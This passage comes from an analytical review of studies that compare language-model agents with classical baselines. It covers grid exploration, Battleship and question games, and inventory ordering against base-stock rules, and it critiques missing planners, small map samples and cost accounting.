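A score of 100% here doesn't show that an agent explores efficiently, because the step limit is generous. On an empty map of this size, an agent that starts in a corner and sweeps back and forth can reveal everything in about 80 moves. An explorer that finishes in 100 steps has the same coverage after 400 steps as one that needs 390.

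Without examples, six of the nine models revealed less of the map than random moves did on Easy and Medium. The main cause was a preference for going up and right. In a corner with walls above and to the right, many models got stuck in loops that lasted from tens of steps to more than 100. On Easy, this often trapped them in the upper-right corner with 30% to 45% of the map revealed. The examples generally weakened the preference for going right.

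The prompt probably contributes to the loops. The map doesn't change while the agent walks through cells it has already revealed, and the only history in the prompt is the last move. A model that returns to a cell therefore gets nearly the same prompt as before and is likely to make the same choice. Sandfuchs and colleagues kept the history short because longer histories had also led to looping.

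The harness draws the map for the model. In *AGI Maze as a Benchmark Framework for World-Modeling Agents* (2026), small models instead had to work from a list of past moves and observations, and none beat a random walk on mazes of 5×4 cells or larger. Even frontier models backtracked needlessly when they saw only part of a grid, which is partly why *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) used fully visible grids.

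### The missing planner

Sandfuchs and colleagues describe frontier exploration and D* Lite as the standard engineering solutions but run neither, because both rely on algorithmic solvers, which conflict with the study's ban on tools. They compare the models only with random moves and the shortest path on the full map.

The ban makes sense as a restriction on the models, since it shows what they can do unaided. It does not justify leaving out a planner that plays the same maps in a separate run, because that planner would not help the model. The study already includes policies that such a rule would exclude. One makes random moves without a language model, and another follows the shortest path, which an algorithmic solver computes with access to the whole map.

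The language model and the classical rules would also have been easy to match on information. The harness keeps the map and supplies the agent's position, so the prompt contains everything that either classical rule needs. As with the arm averages in bandits, the harness tracks this information and the agent only has to choose a move.

Without a planner, the study can't test its hypothesis that examples in the prompt do not close the efficiency gap to classical replanners. Sandfuchs and colleagues also take the gap between the models and the shortest path as a reason to combine models with classical planning. But a classical planner working from the partial map would also take a longer route than the shortest path. The optimistic rule always reaches the goal if a route exists, so it would very probably have done so within 400 steps on all three maps, which only two of the nine models did.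 The study doesn't show whether the rule's routes would have been shorter than GPT-5's.

Other researchers have shown that such runs are practical. In *Failing to Explore* (2026), simple scripted strategies beat the language models on every interactive task and at every budget tested. *Theory of Space* (2026) uses scripted explorers to collect observations for the model, which then only has to draw conclusions from them. If a model does well with the script's observations and badly with its own, the problem is its exploration.

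### Why the shortest path misleads

Suppose two corridors, each 5 steps long, lead to a goal. Exactly one is open, and each is equally likely to be open. An agent can see the blockage only after walking 3 steps in.

A full-information oracle always takes 5 steps. An agent without the map has to guess which corridor to take. If it guesses right, it also takes 5 steps, but if it guesses wrong, it takes 11, because it walks 3 steps in, 3 back and 5 through the other corridor. The average is (5 + 11)/2 = 8, and no policy without the map can do better.

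This perfect agent walks 60% farther than the oracle, which takes the shortest path. With four corridors, one of them open, the best possible average is 14 steps, almost three times the oracle's 5, even though the agent plans just as well as before.

GPT-5's routes averaged 1.8 to 1.9 times the shortest path on Medium and 1.3 times on Hard. These ratios could come from poor planning or from detours that no agent with a 5×5 view could avoid. Comparison with random moves can't separate the two explanations, because random moves took about 300 steps even when they succeeded, and almost any sensible policy would take between 25 and 300. Comparison with a planner that has the same view would narrow that range considerably.

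In the corridor example, the optimistic rule also averages 8 steps, so it is optimal there. It can do badly when it ignores useful knowledge about the hidden part of the map. Suppose the 5-step corridor is open only 10% of the time, while a 6-step corridor is always open. The optimistic rule still tries the shorter corridor first and averages 11.3 steps, whereas an agent that knows the odds takes the longer one and needs 6. A language model could get such knowledge from a notice about building work, for example. The maps of Sandfuchs and colleagues contain no such clues, so general knowledge has little chance to help.

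### What three maps and one prompt can support

Repeated attempts on one map measure how consistently a model behaves on that map, not how well it would do on others. If the left corridor happens to be open and the right one blocked, an agent that always goes left takes 5 steps in every attempt, and one that always goes right takes 11. Thirteen attempts each would make the difference look certain, yet the two agents are equally good over many random maps.

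The same problem affects the real results. GPT-5-mini failed every attempt on Medium and succeeded in every attempt on Hard. This could reflect a general weakness with dead-end bays or one unlucky feature of one map. The difficulty labels can't be used to tell which, since random moves reached the goal about as often on Hard as on Easy. A preference for going up and right also helps or hurts depending on the map's orientation. Rotating and mirroring each layout would have produced eight versions of it without new design work and separated the effect of this preference from the difficulty of the map. Koenig and Likhachev, by comparison, averaged their 2002 navigation results over 50 random terrains at each of seven sizes.

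Results on the three maps show that GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B can cross some unknown grids without tools, and that several other models get stuck in ways that a simple rule never would. Three maps are too few to show how performance changes with difficulty or to rank the models that fall between these two groups.

Sandfuchs and colleagues defend the single prompt on grounds of comparability, reproducibility and engineering realism. They argue that tuning a prompt for each model invites cherry-picking, and they accept that a shared prompt probably understates what each model can do. A shared prompt is a reasonable choice for comparing models, though it does not affect them all equally. Adding the examples cut Llama's success on Easy from 100% to 38% but halved the length of GPT-5-mini's route. The researchers suspect that their template did not reliably switch on Qwen3-235B's optional thinking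 mode, so its poor scores may reflect the template more than the model. An untuned prompt would put the models at a disadvantage in a comparison with a planner, where the question is what the best available system can do.

### What reference policies can see in other grid studies

Three other studies use different comparators. Berseth built Agentick so that different kinds of agent could play the same episodes. *Feedback-Induced Performance Decline in LLM-Based Decision-Making* (Yang, Leitner and Burke, 2025) compared prompted models with random play and a trained policy. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) tested newer models on random maps with a 5×5 view.

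| Study | What the language model sees | Reference policy | What that policy sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandfuchs and colleagues | Revealed map, own position, goal | Shortest path | Whole map |
| Berseth | Current observation, no history | Hand-written programs | Walls, objects and routes, through a programming interface |
| Berseth | Current observation, no history | Trained policy (PPO) | Last four images |
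| Yang and colleagues | Grid as text, including the goal | Trained policy (PPO) | Not stated |
| Pezeshkpour and Hruschka | 5×5 window, recent moves and events | None | – |

PPO is a common reinforcement-learning method, which improves a policy by trial and error.

Agentick covers much more than three fixed maps. A program generates the layouts, and every agent plays the same 25 seeds of each task at four difficulty levels, for a total of 3,700 episodes. Scores run from 0 for random play to 1 for the reference program, so their meaning depends on what information that program has. In one task, fog limits the agent's view to one cell. The interface used to write the reference programs can list every wall on the map, and Berseth does not state whether the fog restricts it. If the fog doesn't restrict it, the reference program for that task is a full-information oracle, and a score of 1 may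 be impossible for an agent with the limited view.

The language models are also handicapped because neither built-in harness gives them any history, and Berseth capped the commercial models' replies at 100 tokens, or a few sentences. GPT-5 mini still scored 0.348 on the tasks meant to test memory, even though it had no memory, so this category partly measures something else.

The best agent overall was Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model, after it was trained to imitate 250,000 moves made by the hand-written reference programs. Training raised its score when answering directly from 0.023 to 0.447, which is still less than half of the reference programs' advantage over random play. It scored highest in navigation, with 0.568 compared with 0.456 for GPT-5 mini and 0.250 for PPO, while PPO scored highest in tasks with several agents.

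The Agentick website calls it a "fair comparison" to run PPO on images, GPT-4 on text and a hand-written planner on the underlying state data. Berseth's paper is more careful and notes that the agents are not matched on compute, supervision or form of observation. The shared seeds would make it easy to add a better test, in which a planner reads the same text as the language model.

Yang and colleagues ran 100 episodes on each of three small grids. With a basic prompt, Llama 3.1 8B reached the goal in 98% of episodes on an empty 5×5 grid, 98% on an empty 16×16 grid and 31% on a 9×9 grid with an internal wall. Random play reached it in 44%, 11% and 6% of episodes, respectively. PPO reached it in 100% of episodes on all three grids, after 30,000 to 3 million training steps.

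Extra feedback often made the models worse. Giving Llama its own summary of its strategy at each step reduced its success to 0% on every grid. Because random play reaches 44% where Llama scored zero, repeated moves or unusable replies seem a more likely cause than weak planning. The much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B was hardly affected on the 5×5 grid, so feedback does not cause such a large drop in every model.

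This experiment shows how far general knowledge can replace training, but not whether a language model is better than a simple rule. The text grid includes the walls and the goal, so a breadth-first search could solve every episode without training. *Exploration with Foundation Models* doesn't show whether a language model is better than a simple rule either. In its task, the goal is hidden in a 5×5 grid and the agent sees only its own coordinates. Language models searched the same cells repeatedly, while a trained policy with memory eventually solved the task. An agent that starts in a corner and walks back and forth along successive rows would find the goal within 24 moves, without training.

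Pezeshkpour and Hruschka used 50 random maps for each grid size, a clear improvement on fixed layouts. Their agents must collect three keys and leave through a door while sensors fail, hazards spread and the rules change. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest success rate on 6×6 grids, at 50%, and GPT-5.2 reached 48%. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka interpret the results as showing a large gap between solving tasks and coping with realistic conditions.

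The size of that gap is hard to judge without a reference policy. The map generator guarantees only two keys and two special tiles, and each tile yields a key at most half of the time. If a map has no other source of keys, even a perfect player finds a third key in at most 75% of games. Some maps do have other sources, so the best achievable rate is unknown, but a scripted player with access to the hidden rules could have provided an estimate.

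## Battleship with a greedy rule, language models and Bayesian tools

Most of the grid-map experiments did not test a simple rule on the same maps as the language models. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) does include such a rule, and uses a version of Battleship to compare a greedy shooting rule, three language models, and hybrids in which a model writes questions and ordinary code calculates the probabilities.

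In Collaborative Battleship, a Captain and a Spotter work together to sink four ships hidden on an 8×8 board. The ships are each two to five tiles long, and the Captain knows their lengths but not their positions. On each turn, the Captain shoots at a tile or asks a question in plain English. The Spotter sees the whole board but can answer only "yes" or "no". The Captain has 40 shots and 15 questions, and the game ends when all the ships have sunk or the shots run out.

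Each strategy played 54 games, with three seeds on each of 18 boards. GPT-5 was the Spotter in all of them, so that the quality of the answers would not favour one Captain over another. Grand and colleagues also recruited 42 people online, who played 126 games in pairs on the same boards.

### Sampled boards as a belief

The ships can be arranged in about a billion (2³⁰) ways. Running every candidate question on all of them would take too long, so the hybrids use a sample of complete boards that fit the tiles revealed so far. Each board has a weight, and these weights form the belief. To find the chance that tile D4 holds part of a ship, the program adds up the weights of the boards with a ship there.

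A language model translates each question into a short Python function that returns yes or no for any board. When the Spotter answers, the program runs this function on every sampled board. It multiplies a board's weight by 0.9 if the result matches the Spotter's answer and by 0.1 if it doesn't, based on an assumed error rate of 10% in the answers. It then rescales the weights to add up to one.

On a strip of six tiles, a single ship two tiles long has five possible positions, each with a probability of 20%. The Captain asks whether the ship lies entirely within the first three tiles, which is true for two of the positions. If the Spotter says yes, and the Spotter's answers are wrong 10% of the time, the combined probability of those two positions rises from 40% to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.06) = 86%. The other three still have a combined probability of 14%, so the Captain can recover from a wrong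 answer.

### Expected information gain

The expected information gain (EIG) of a question is the average amount by which its answer should reduce uncertainty about the board. If p is the current probability that the true answer is yes and ε is the Spotter's error rate, then

EIG = H(ε + (1 − 2ε)p) − H(ε), where H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x)

The first term is the uncertainty about what the Spotter will say, and the second is the part of it that comes from the Spotter's mistakes. With ε = 0.1, a question that splits the belief evenly gives 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits of information. A split of 25 to 75 gives H(0.3) − 0.469 = 0.412 bits, so a fairly lopsided question is still useful. A question whose true answer is already certain gives no information.

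The maximum depends on the assumed error rate. In a separate test on questions that people had asked, GPT-5 answered 6% incorrectly, and at that rate the maximum would be 0.67 bits.

At the assumed noise rate, fifteen perfect questions supply at most 8 bits, but identifying one of a billion equally likely boards takes 30 bits. The Captain must learn the rest by shooting. Shot results are noise-free, so even a shot with a 20% chance of hitting yields 0.72 bits, more than the best possible question. A rule that only shoots therefore gathers a lot of information.

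### Rules for asking and shooting

Grand and colleagues could switch on three Bayesian components separately:

- **Question rule (Q):** the language model proposes up to ten questions, and the program asks the one with the highest EIG.
- **Move rule (M):** the program shoots at the hidden tile that is most likely to contain a ship.
- **Decision rule (D):** the program looks one step ahead to choose between asking and shooting.

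In the strip example, each of the four middle tiles has a 40% chance of a hit. If the Captain asks the question first, the best tile has an 86% chance after a "yes" and a 62% chance after a "no", for an average of 72%. Under the decision rule, the Captain asks only if 72% multiplied by a discount factor is still above 40%. Without the discount, the Captain would ask any question that could improve the choice of tile, because on average an answer can't lower the best tile's chance of a hit.

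The formula Grand and colleagues give for this step averages the chance of a hit at one fixed tile over both possible answers. That average always equals the current chance, so a program that followed the formula literally would never ask a question. Their program used nearly all of its 15 questions, so it presumably picks the best tile separately for each answer.

The Greedy baseline uses only the move rule, with a belief based only on the tiles it has revealed. It asks no questions and needs no language model. It is a more exact version of a method that strong human players use. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) turns that method into a scripted opponent, which shoots in a checkerboard pattern, sinks any ship it finds, and then resumes the pattern. When the shortest ship has two tiles, every ship covers both colours of the checkerboard, so shooting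 at the tiles of one colour, half of the board, is enough to find them all.

### Scores, win rates and costs

The main score, F1, is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of shots that hit, and recall, the share of ship tiles found. Questions don't affect the score. For a Captain that sinks every ship, F1 depends only on the number of shots. On a board with 13 ship tiles, about the average here, 21 shots give an F1 of 0.76 and 29 shots give 0.62.

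| Captain | F1 | Shots | Questions | Bits per question | Token cost, 54 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.317 | 40.0 | 0 | – | – |
| Greedy | 0.614 | 28.8 | 0 | – | – |
| People | 0.615 | 28.3 | 8.2 | 0.351 | – |
| Llama-4-Scout alone | 0.367 | 30.4 | 14.9 | 0.242 | $1.20 |
| with Q | 0.393 | 29.4 | 14.8 | 0.469 | $2.50 |
| with M | 0.685 | 24.9 | 14.3 | 0.266 | $0.60 |
| with Q and M | 0.741 | 21.7 | 13.9 | 0.479 | $1.85 |
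| with Q, M and D | 0.764 | 21.0 | 15.0 | 0.490 | $1.44 |
| GPT-4o alone | 0.450 | 36.6 | 14.1 | 0.296 | $35.06 |
| with Q | 0.471 | 36.4 | 14.3 | 0.476 | $81.49 |
| with M | 0.727 | 22.4 | 12.0 | 0.348 | $18.74 |
| with Q and M | 0.753 | 21.1 | 11.6 | 0.501 | $53.01 |
| with Q, M and D | 0.782 | 20.1 | 15.0 | 0.513 | $50.82 |
| GPT-5 alone | 0.716 | 22.8 | 8.0 | 0.470 | $143.83 |
| with Q | 0.698 | 23.8 | 7.7 | 0.499 | $368.24 |
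| with M | 0.708 | 23.3 | 8.0 | 0.474 | $82.97 |
| with Q and M | 0.722 | 22.4 | 7.2 | 0.499 | $278.52 |

With all three components, Llama-4-Scout, a small model from Meta, overtook GPT-5 at about 1% of its cost. Grand and colleagues also paired games on the same board and counted a win for the Captain that sank all the ships in fewer shots. Llama's win rate rose from 8% to 82% against people and from 0% to 67% against GPT-5. The full GPT-4o hybrid had similar win rates at about 35% of GPT-5's cost. These costs cover only the Captain's tokens, so the figure for Llama's full hybrid, less than 3 cents per game, excludes the cost of GPT-5 answering its 15 questions.

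Grand and colleagues describe the hybrids as superhuman. However, the greedy rule scored 0.614 without asking any questions, about the same as the average participant, who scored 0.615 and asked eight questions per game. Participants did not need any experience of Battleship. Valerio Pepe, one of the researchers, told MIT News (2026), in *Teaching AI agents to ask better questions by playing "Battleship"*, that expert players are still hard for all the models to beat.

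The greedy rule also scored far above Llama and GPT-4o playing alone, although those two models each asked 14 or 15 questions per game. Of the three models, only GPT-5 beat the rule playing alone.

### Which component produces the gain

Better questions alone hardly improved F1. The question rule nearly doubled the information in Llama's questions and cut the share of useless ones from 18.5% to 0.2%, but Llama's F1 rose by only 0.026. GPT-4o's rose by 0.021 and GPT-5's fell by 0.018, so differences of this size may be chance.

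The move rule alone raised F1 by 0.318 for Llama and 0.277 for GPT-4o. It is the classical heuristic that Greedy uses, with the Spotter's answers added to the belief. It also halved token use, because code now chose the shots.

The figures suggest that the weaker models mainly had trouble using what they learned. Multiplying the number of questions by the average gain gives about 3.6 bits per game for Llama alone and about 3.8 for GPT-5, yet GPT-5 scored almost twice as high. The averages also make Llama's questions look slightly better than they were, since it asked most of them at the start of the game, when there was more to find out. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) divides each question's EIG by the remaining uncertainty, so that early and late questions are comparable.

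Some of Llama's poor performance may have had little to do with reasoning about uncertainty. Under the rules, a game ends before the 40th shot only if the Captain has sunk every ship. Llama averaged 30.4 shots while finding just 63% of the ship tiles, which is very hard to reconcile with that rule. It probably lost turns in some other way, such as by naming tiles it had already revealed. The move rule considers only hidden tiles, so it would also prevent that kind of error.

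Once the move rule was in place, better questions added 0.056 for Llama and 0.026 for GPT-4o. The decision rule then added 0.023 for Llama and 0.029 for GPT-4o. It also increased GPT-4o's number of questions from 11.6 to 15.0, so GPT-4o's improvement may come from asking more questions rather than from better timing.

None of this clearly changed how well GPT-5 played. With the same kind of questions, its own shots were about as good as the move rule's, and Grand and colleagues suggest that it may already use similar strategies internally.

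### What the questions add to the greedy rule

Greedy and the full hybrids choose their shots in the same way, so the gap between them measures how much the questions help. The gap is 0.150 for Llama and 0.168 for GPT-4o, a substantial gain of about eight to nine fewer shots per game. Llama's total improvement is 0.397, but 0.247 of that only brings it level with Greedy, which needs no language model. For GPT-4o, that share is about half.

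The size of the gain also depends on not counting questions as turns. If each question used up a turn, as a shot does, Greedy would finish in 28.8 turns, fewer than any other Captain in the table. GPT-5 with Q and M would need 29.5 turns, the full GPT-4o hybrid 35.0 and the full Llama hybrid 36.0. The hybrids would presumably ask fewer questions under that rule, so these totals are not a fair estimate of how well they could do. Still, Llama's questions saved only about half a shot each. Someone who has to pay for each laboratory test or each minute of an expert's time would need to know the price before choosing the hybrid over Greedy.

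The lack of a penalty for asking questions also complicates the comparison with GPT-5, which used only eight of its 15. Its prompt included an instruction to find the ships "as efficiently as possible" and the number of questions left, but not the fact that unused questions earn nothing, so saving them was a reasonable interpretation. The researchers did not run GPT-5 with the decision rule because of the cost, so part of the hybrids' advantage over it may come from asking almost twice as many questions.

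A more important omission is a hybrid without a language model, in which code would ask whether any ship lies in a given rectangle of tiles. An 8×8 board has 1,296 such rectangles, and the code could score them all using the sampled boards. GPT-4o asked one such question, "Does row F contain any part of a ship?", which was worth 0.53 bits, the maximum. Since nobody ran this Captain, the gap of 0.150 to 0.168 is the value of asking questions, and the language model's own contribution could be much smaller.

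An earlier study by the same group, *Loose LIPS Sink Ships* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2024), did include a control of this kind. It compared questions from language models with questions from a hand-written grammar on 18 partly revealed 6×6 boards. The grammar is a set of rules that assembles questions from building blocks such as ship sizes and locations. Answers could be numbers or positions as well as yes or no, so one question could yield more than one bit. A single random question from the grammar averaged 0.36 bits, compared with 0.65 for CodeLlama-7b and 0.77 for GPT-4 with examples. People averaged 1.27 bits.

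The language models therefore made better first suggestions, but their advantage shrank quickly when the program could choose from several. With the best of five samples, the grammar did about as well as both models. Grammar samples also take very little compute. The researchers drew 100,000 of them, compared with 100 per board from each model. If this result carries over to full games, a grammar might replace the language model in the hybrid with little or no loss in performance.

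### Turning free language into programs

The stronger argument for using a language model is that it can handle questions nobody has listed in advance. People asked their Spotters questions such as "Is red close to green?" and "is it in either row c or e?", where "it" meant a ship from the previous question. A grammar would need a new rule for each of these. A language model can turn many of them into functions, which code can then run on the real board or on a thousand imagined ones.

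Grand and colleagues measured this ability on 931 questions from the human games. Fifteen models played the Spotter, either answering directly or writing a program that computed the answer. Reasoning step by step and then writing a program raised accuracy by 14.7 percentage points on average. GPT-4o improved from 67.7% to 88.8%, Llama-4-Scout from 62.2% to 78.4%, and GPT-5 from 92.4% to 94.0%. People were right 92.5% of the time.

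Translation still fails on some questions. About two fifths of the human questions depended on the course of the game or were vague or ambiguous, and on these even GPT-5 with a program reached only 88% accuracy. One example program in the appendix is printed under a question about row E but checks column 5. The assumed error rate of 10% partly protects the belief from such mistakes, since no single answer can eliminate a board.

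### The hand-written board sampler

The hybrids depend on a human-written program that encodes the rules of the game exactly and generates complete, legal boards consistent with what the Captain has seen. The language models playing alone had the same rules in words but no code to apply them. The comparison between the full Llama hybrid and GPT-5 alone is therefore between a small model with a purpose-built simulator and a large model without one.

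Greedy also needs the sampler, so it is the fairer comparison for the hybrids. Grand and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and suggest that future systems could learn the sampler. Curtis and colleagues already had a language model write the simulator from demonstrations in the Tiger problem and several grid worlds. A current agent with access to code could very likely do the same for a game as simple as Battleship, and the comparison with Greedy would then involve much less human help.

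Outside board games, the set of possibilities is often open-ended. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) studies 20 Questions, where the player must identify an animal or a plant without a list of candidates. One method it tests asks the language model to suggest possible answers, then picks the question with the highest EIG over those suggestions. With Qwen2.5-14B, an older open-weight model, this beat ordinary prompting on plants but did substantially worse on animals. Even a question that splits the suggested answers perfectly can be of little use if the suggestions are poor.

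Hartmann and colleagues instead trained the model with EIG as part of the reward. This more than doubled the 7B version's success rate, and each game cost less than 4% as much to run as with the sampling method.

### Guess Who?

Grand and colleagues repeated the experiment with *Guess Who?*, in which the player identifies one character from a list by asking about traits such as hair colour or glasses. They used 100 characters and allowed eight yes/no questions and one guess. GPT-5 again gave the answers. The move rule becomes a guessing rule that names the most probable character. There is no decision rule because the player always asks all eight questions before guessing.

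| Strategy | Llama-4-Scout | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 30.0% | 61.7% |
| with Q | 45.0% | 72.9% |
| with M | 55.0% | 66.7% |
| with Q and M | 72.4% | 90.0% |

Each strategy was due to play 60 games, but 72.4% and 72.9% are not possible with 60 games and instead fit 58 and 59. With so few games, GPT-4o's increase from 61.7% to 66.7% could easily be chance. The combined improvements are too large to be easily explained by chance. Better questions alone also helped more than in Battleship, by 15 points for Llama and 11 for GPT-4o.

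This time the hybrid needed no hand-written simulator. The list of characters supplied the possibilities, and a language model judged which of them fitted each answer. The method therefore works in a second game, but this doesn't show that a language model is the best way to play it. The researchers left out Random and Greedy because both would guess without asking and be right 1% of the time. But a classical player could ask questions too. It could ask about the trait in the table that splits the remaining characters most evenly, or sort the names and ask whether the right one is in the first half. Seven correct answers about sorted names are always enough, since 2⁷ is 128. The instructions call for questions about traits, so asking about sorted names would go against their intent, but splitting by trait would not.

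### A question game with 2026 models

Grand and colleagues tested no model newer than GPT-5. The closest evidence on 2026 models comes from *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (Potash, 2026), which uses a related game without a board. A questioner sees between 4 and 1,024 Wikipedia paragraphs and has to identify the secret one. A second copy of the same model sees only that paragraph and answers yes or no. The questioner gets log₂ N questions for N paragraphs, or ten for 1,024, so every question has to split the remaining candidates almost evenly.

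Each of six models played 68 games. Claude Opus 5 won 28, while Kimi K3, Grok 4.6, GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each won between 45 and 56. For these five, the win rate fell with the number of questions as if each round succeeded 92.8% of the time, which gives a 47% win rate for ten rounds. The models almost never named a paragraph that the answers had ruled out. They lost because some answers were wrong and some questions did not separate the target from the other candidates. Llama-4-Scout had a different weakness in Battleship, where it had plenty of information but used it badly.

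Models that got more information per question also won more often (r = 0.88), though this correlation is based on only six models. Only two models averaged a full bit per question, and the same two were the only ones that sometimes split the paragraphs by title, for instance by first letter. A short program could split them by title on every turn by sorting the titles and asking whether the target comes before the middle one. It would win every game in which the answerer compared the titles correctly. Potash did not run such a program, so the win counts show how the models rank but not how far they fall short of a simple rule.

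## Inventory ordering against base-stock rules

A language model that orders stock for a shop or warehouse competes with classical rules that many companies already use. Future demand is hidden, and usually so are its average, spread and seasonal pattern.

### From a single order to a base-stock rule

In the newsvendor problem, a seller chooses an order quantity before knowing demand and cannot reorder. Each unit of unmet demand incurs an underage cost, usually the lost profit, and each unsold unit incurs an overage cost.

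Suppose each unit of unmet demand costs the seller 9 and each unsold unit costs 3. If F is the probability that demand is below the current order, ordering one more unit saves 9 with probability 1 − F and wastes 3 with probability F. The expected saving equals the expected waste when 9(1 − F) = 3F, so F = 9/(9 + 3) = 0.75, and the seller should order at the 75th percentile of demand. If demand is normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 20, that is 100 + 0.674 × 20, or about 113 units.

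This order has an average cost of about 76. Ordering the mean of 100 costs about 96, and ordering 107, halfway between the two, costs about 81, so halving the error cuts the extra cost from about 20 to about 5.

A base-stock rule extends this to repeated orders. The seller sets a target for the inventory position, which is the stock on the shelf plus everything on the way, and orders the difference each period. If deliveries take L periods, the usual target is

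(1 + L) × mean + z × standard deviation × √(1 + L)

where z is the safety factor, 0.674 in the example. With a delay of four periods, the target is about 530. A seller with 180 units on the shelf and 310 on the way orders 40. One who forgot the goods in transit would order 350.

A base-stock rule isn't always optimal when customers don't wait for out-of-stock goods. A common variant, the capped base-stock rule, also limits the size of each order.

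### The beer game

The beer game is a classroom simulation from the 1960s. A retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory form a chain, and each places one order a week with the next firm up. Goods typically take two weeks to arrive. Firms pay for stock they hold and for orders they can't yet fill, and the players try to minimise the chain's total cost. Only the retailer sees customer demand, while the other firms see just the orders they receive, so a wholesaler can't tell a real rise in demand from panicked over-ordering by the retailer.

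Orders usually swing more widely the further a firm is from the end customer, which is known as the bullwhip effect. A base-stock rule with a fixed target doesn't cause it, because once a firm has reached its target, each order replaces what its own customers have just ordered. Swings start when players forget goods in transit or raise their targets after a shortage.

Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, put language models in all four roles and ran each set-up 30 times, with 25 weeks per run. The average cost was 1,585 with the small open-weight model Qwen3-4B, 3,927 with GPT-5 mini and 4,026 with Llama 4 Maverick. GPT-5 mini's most expensive run cost 8,644. Training Qwen on simulated games reduced its average cost to 952.

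Even before training, Qwen's costs were 77% lower than those of student teams. The researchers report no base-stock result, but one of their experiments allows an indirect comparison. When customers bought exactly four units every week, the models' orders still varied from run to run, especially at the distributor and the factory. A fixed-target rule would settle at four units a week at every firm. In the standard game, having the model answer 100 times and taking the most common answer did not remove the variation.

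### Ordering biases in AIM-Bench

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *AIM-Bench*, tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-72B in five environments:

- a newsvendor problem repeated for 20 rounds
- replenishment over many periods, with random demand and delivery times
- the beer game
- a central warehouse that supplies smaller ones
- a supply network with a regular supplier and a faster, more expensive one

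One aim was to find out whether the models have the same ordering biases as people, who tend to order too close to average demand. The anchoring factor α measures this bias:

order = mean + (1 − α) × (best order − mean)

An α of 0 means no bias, and an α of 1 means ordering the mean. GPT-4o scored 1 and 0.925 under two wordings of the task, one about profit and one about cost. GPT-4.1 scored 0.405, and Gemini showed no anchoring. DeepSeek scored 1.375, so it adjusted in the wrong direction and would have ordered 95 units in the example above. A prompt that encouraged careful reflection reduced Qwen's α from 0.70 to 0.255. The models were less prone than people to chase the previous round's demand.

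A bias may add little to costs. In the same example, GPT-4.1's factor of 0.405 would add only about 4%, while a factor of 1 would add about 26%.

The bias also did not predict costs in the other environments. In the beer game, Gemini had the highest average cost per period (30.38) and DeepSeek the lowest (14.72). Gemini had the strongest bullwhip effect, with orders varying 19 to 29 times as much at one stage as at the stage below. Sharing information between firms cut one of Qwen's bullwhip ratios from 13.78 to 4.45.

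AIM-Bench's results include no standard ordering rule, so they do not show whether the models' orders cost more than such a rule's would. For multi-period replenishment, Zhao and colleagues compare each order with the best one in hindsight, calculated from actual demand. In the newsvendor example, hindsight would reduce the cost to zero, whereas the best order without it still costs 76. Average costs in this environment ranged from 332 for GPT-4.1 to 1,090 for GPT-4o. Some models clearly ordered badly, but a base-stock rule might have done better or worse than GPT-4.1.

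Some researchers want models to share human biases. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) and *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) use language models as stand-ins for human players in the beer game, so they count a bullwhip effect as a success.

### A rule and a model with the same sales history

*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) makes the comparison that AIM-Bench lacks. Its benchmark, InventoryBench, contains 1,320 ordering problems. In 720 of them, demand is artificial and lasts 50 periods. The other 600 use weekly sales of 200 H&M fashion products over 47 weeks. Depending on the problem, orders arrive immediately, after four periods, or after an unpredictable delay. In problems with unpredictable delays, about 30% of orders never arrive. The profit on a sale is 1, 4 or 19 times the cost of holding a unit for one period.

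The classical method is a capped base-stock rule that starts with five past demands, as the model does. Each period, it recalculates the mean and standard deviation from all demands so far. The score is profit divided by the revenue from meeting all demand with no leftover stock, and losses count as zero.

Baek and colleagues tested the rule and the model alone and in two combinations. In one, the model sees the rule's suggested order and can change it. In the other, the model forecasts demand and the rule calculates the order. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SabreAgent*, broke down the published scores by category, which gives these averages for Gemini 3 Flash:

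| Method | All problems | No lost orders | Some lost orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | 0.445 | 0.590 | 0.154 |
| Gemini alone | 0.494 | 0.565 | 0.353 |
| Gemini revises the rule's order | 0.538 | 0.615 | 0.385 |
| Rule uses Gemini's forecast | 0.501 | 0.631 | 0.241 |

Gemini's overall lead over the rule comes entirely from the problems with lost orders. The rule keeps counting a lost order as stock on its way, so it orders too little. Gemini often stopped counting deliveries that were long overdue. A programmer could make the rule do the same by writing off orders that are several periods late.

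Where no orders were lost, the rule did better than Gemini alone, and the combinations did better than either. The results depend on how demand behaved:

| Demand, no lost orders | Rule alone | Gemini alone | Rule with Gemini's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.802 | 0.653 | 0.780 |
| Sudden rise | 0.774 | 0.703 | 0.800 |
| Sudden fall | 0.557 | 0.567 | 0.656 |
| Rising trend | 0.626 | 0.749 | 0.791 |
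| Falling trend | 0.521 | 0.597 | 0.657 |
| Seasonal cycle | 0.676 | 0.585 | 0.661 |

The rule adapts slowly because it gives every past demand equal weight. If demand averages 100 for 20 observations and then doubles, the rule's estimate is only 133 after ten more. Gemini reacted faster, but sometimes to noise. In one problem with stable demand around 100, it treated a single demand of 145 as a lasting change and forecast 145 to 150 for the next period. The next five demands were 115, 89, 102, 73 and 63.

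Gemini's orders also largely failed to reflect the newsvendor trade-off. As the profit per sale rose from 1 to 19 times the holding cost, the share of periods with stock left over rose from 47% to 60% with the rule, but only from 74% to 76% with Gemini on its own.

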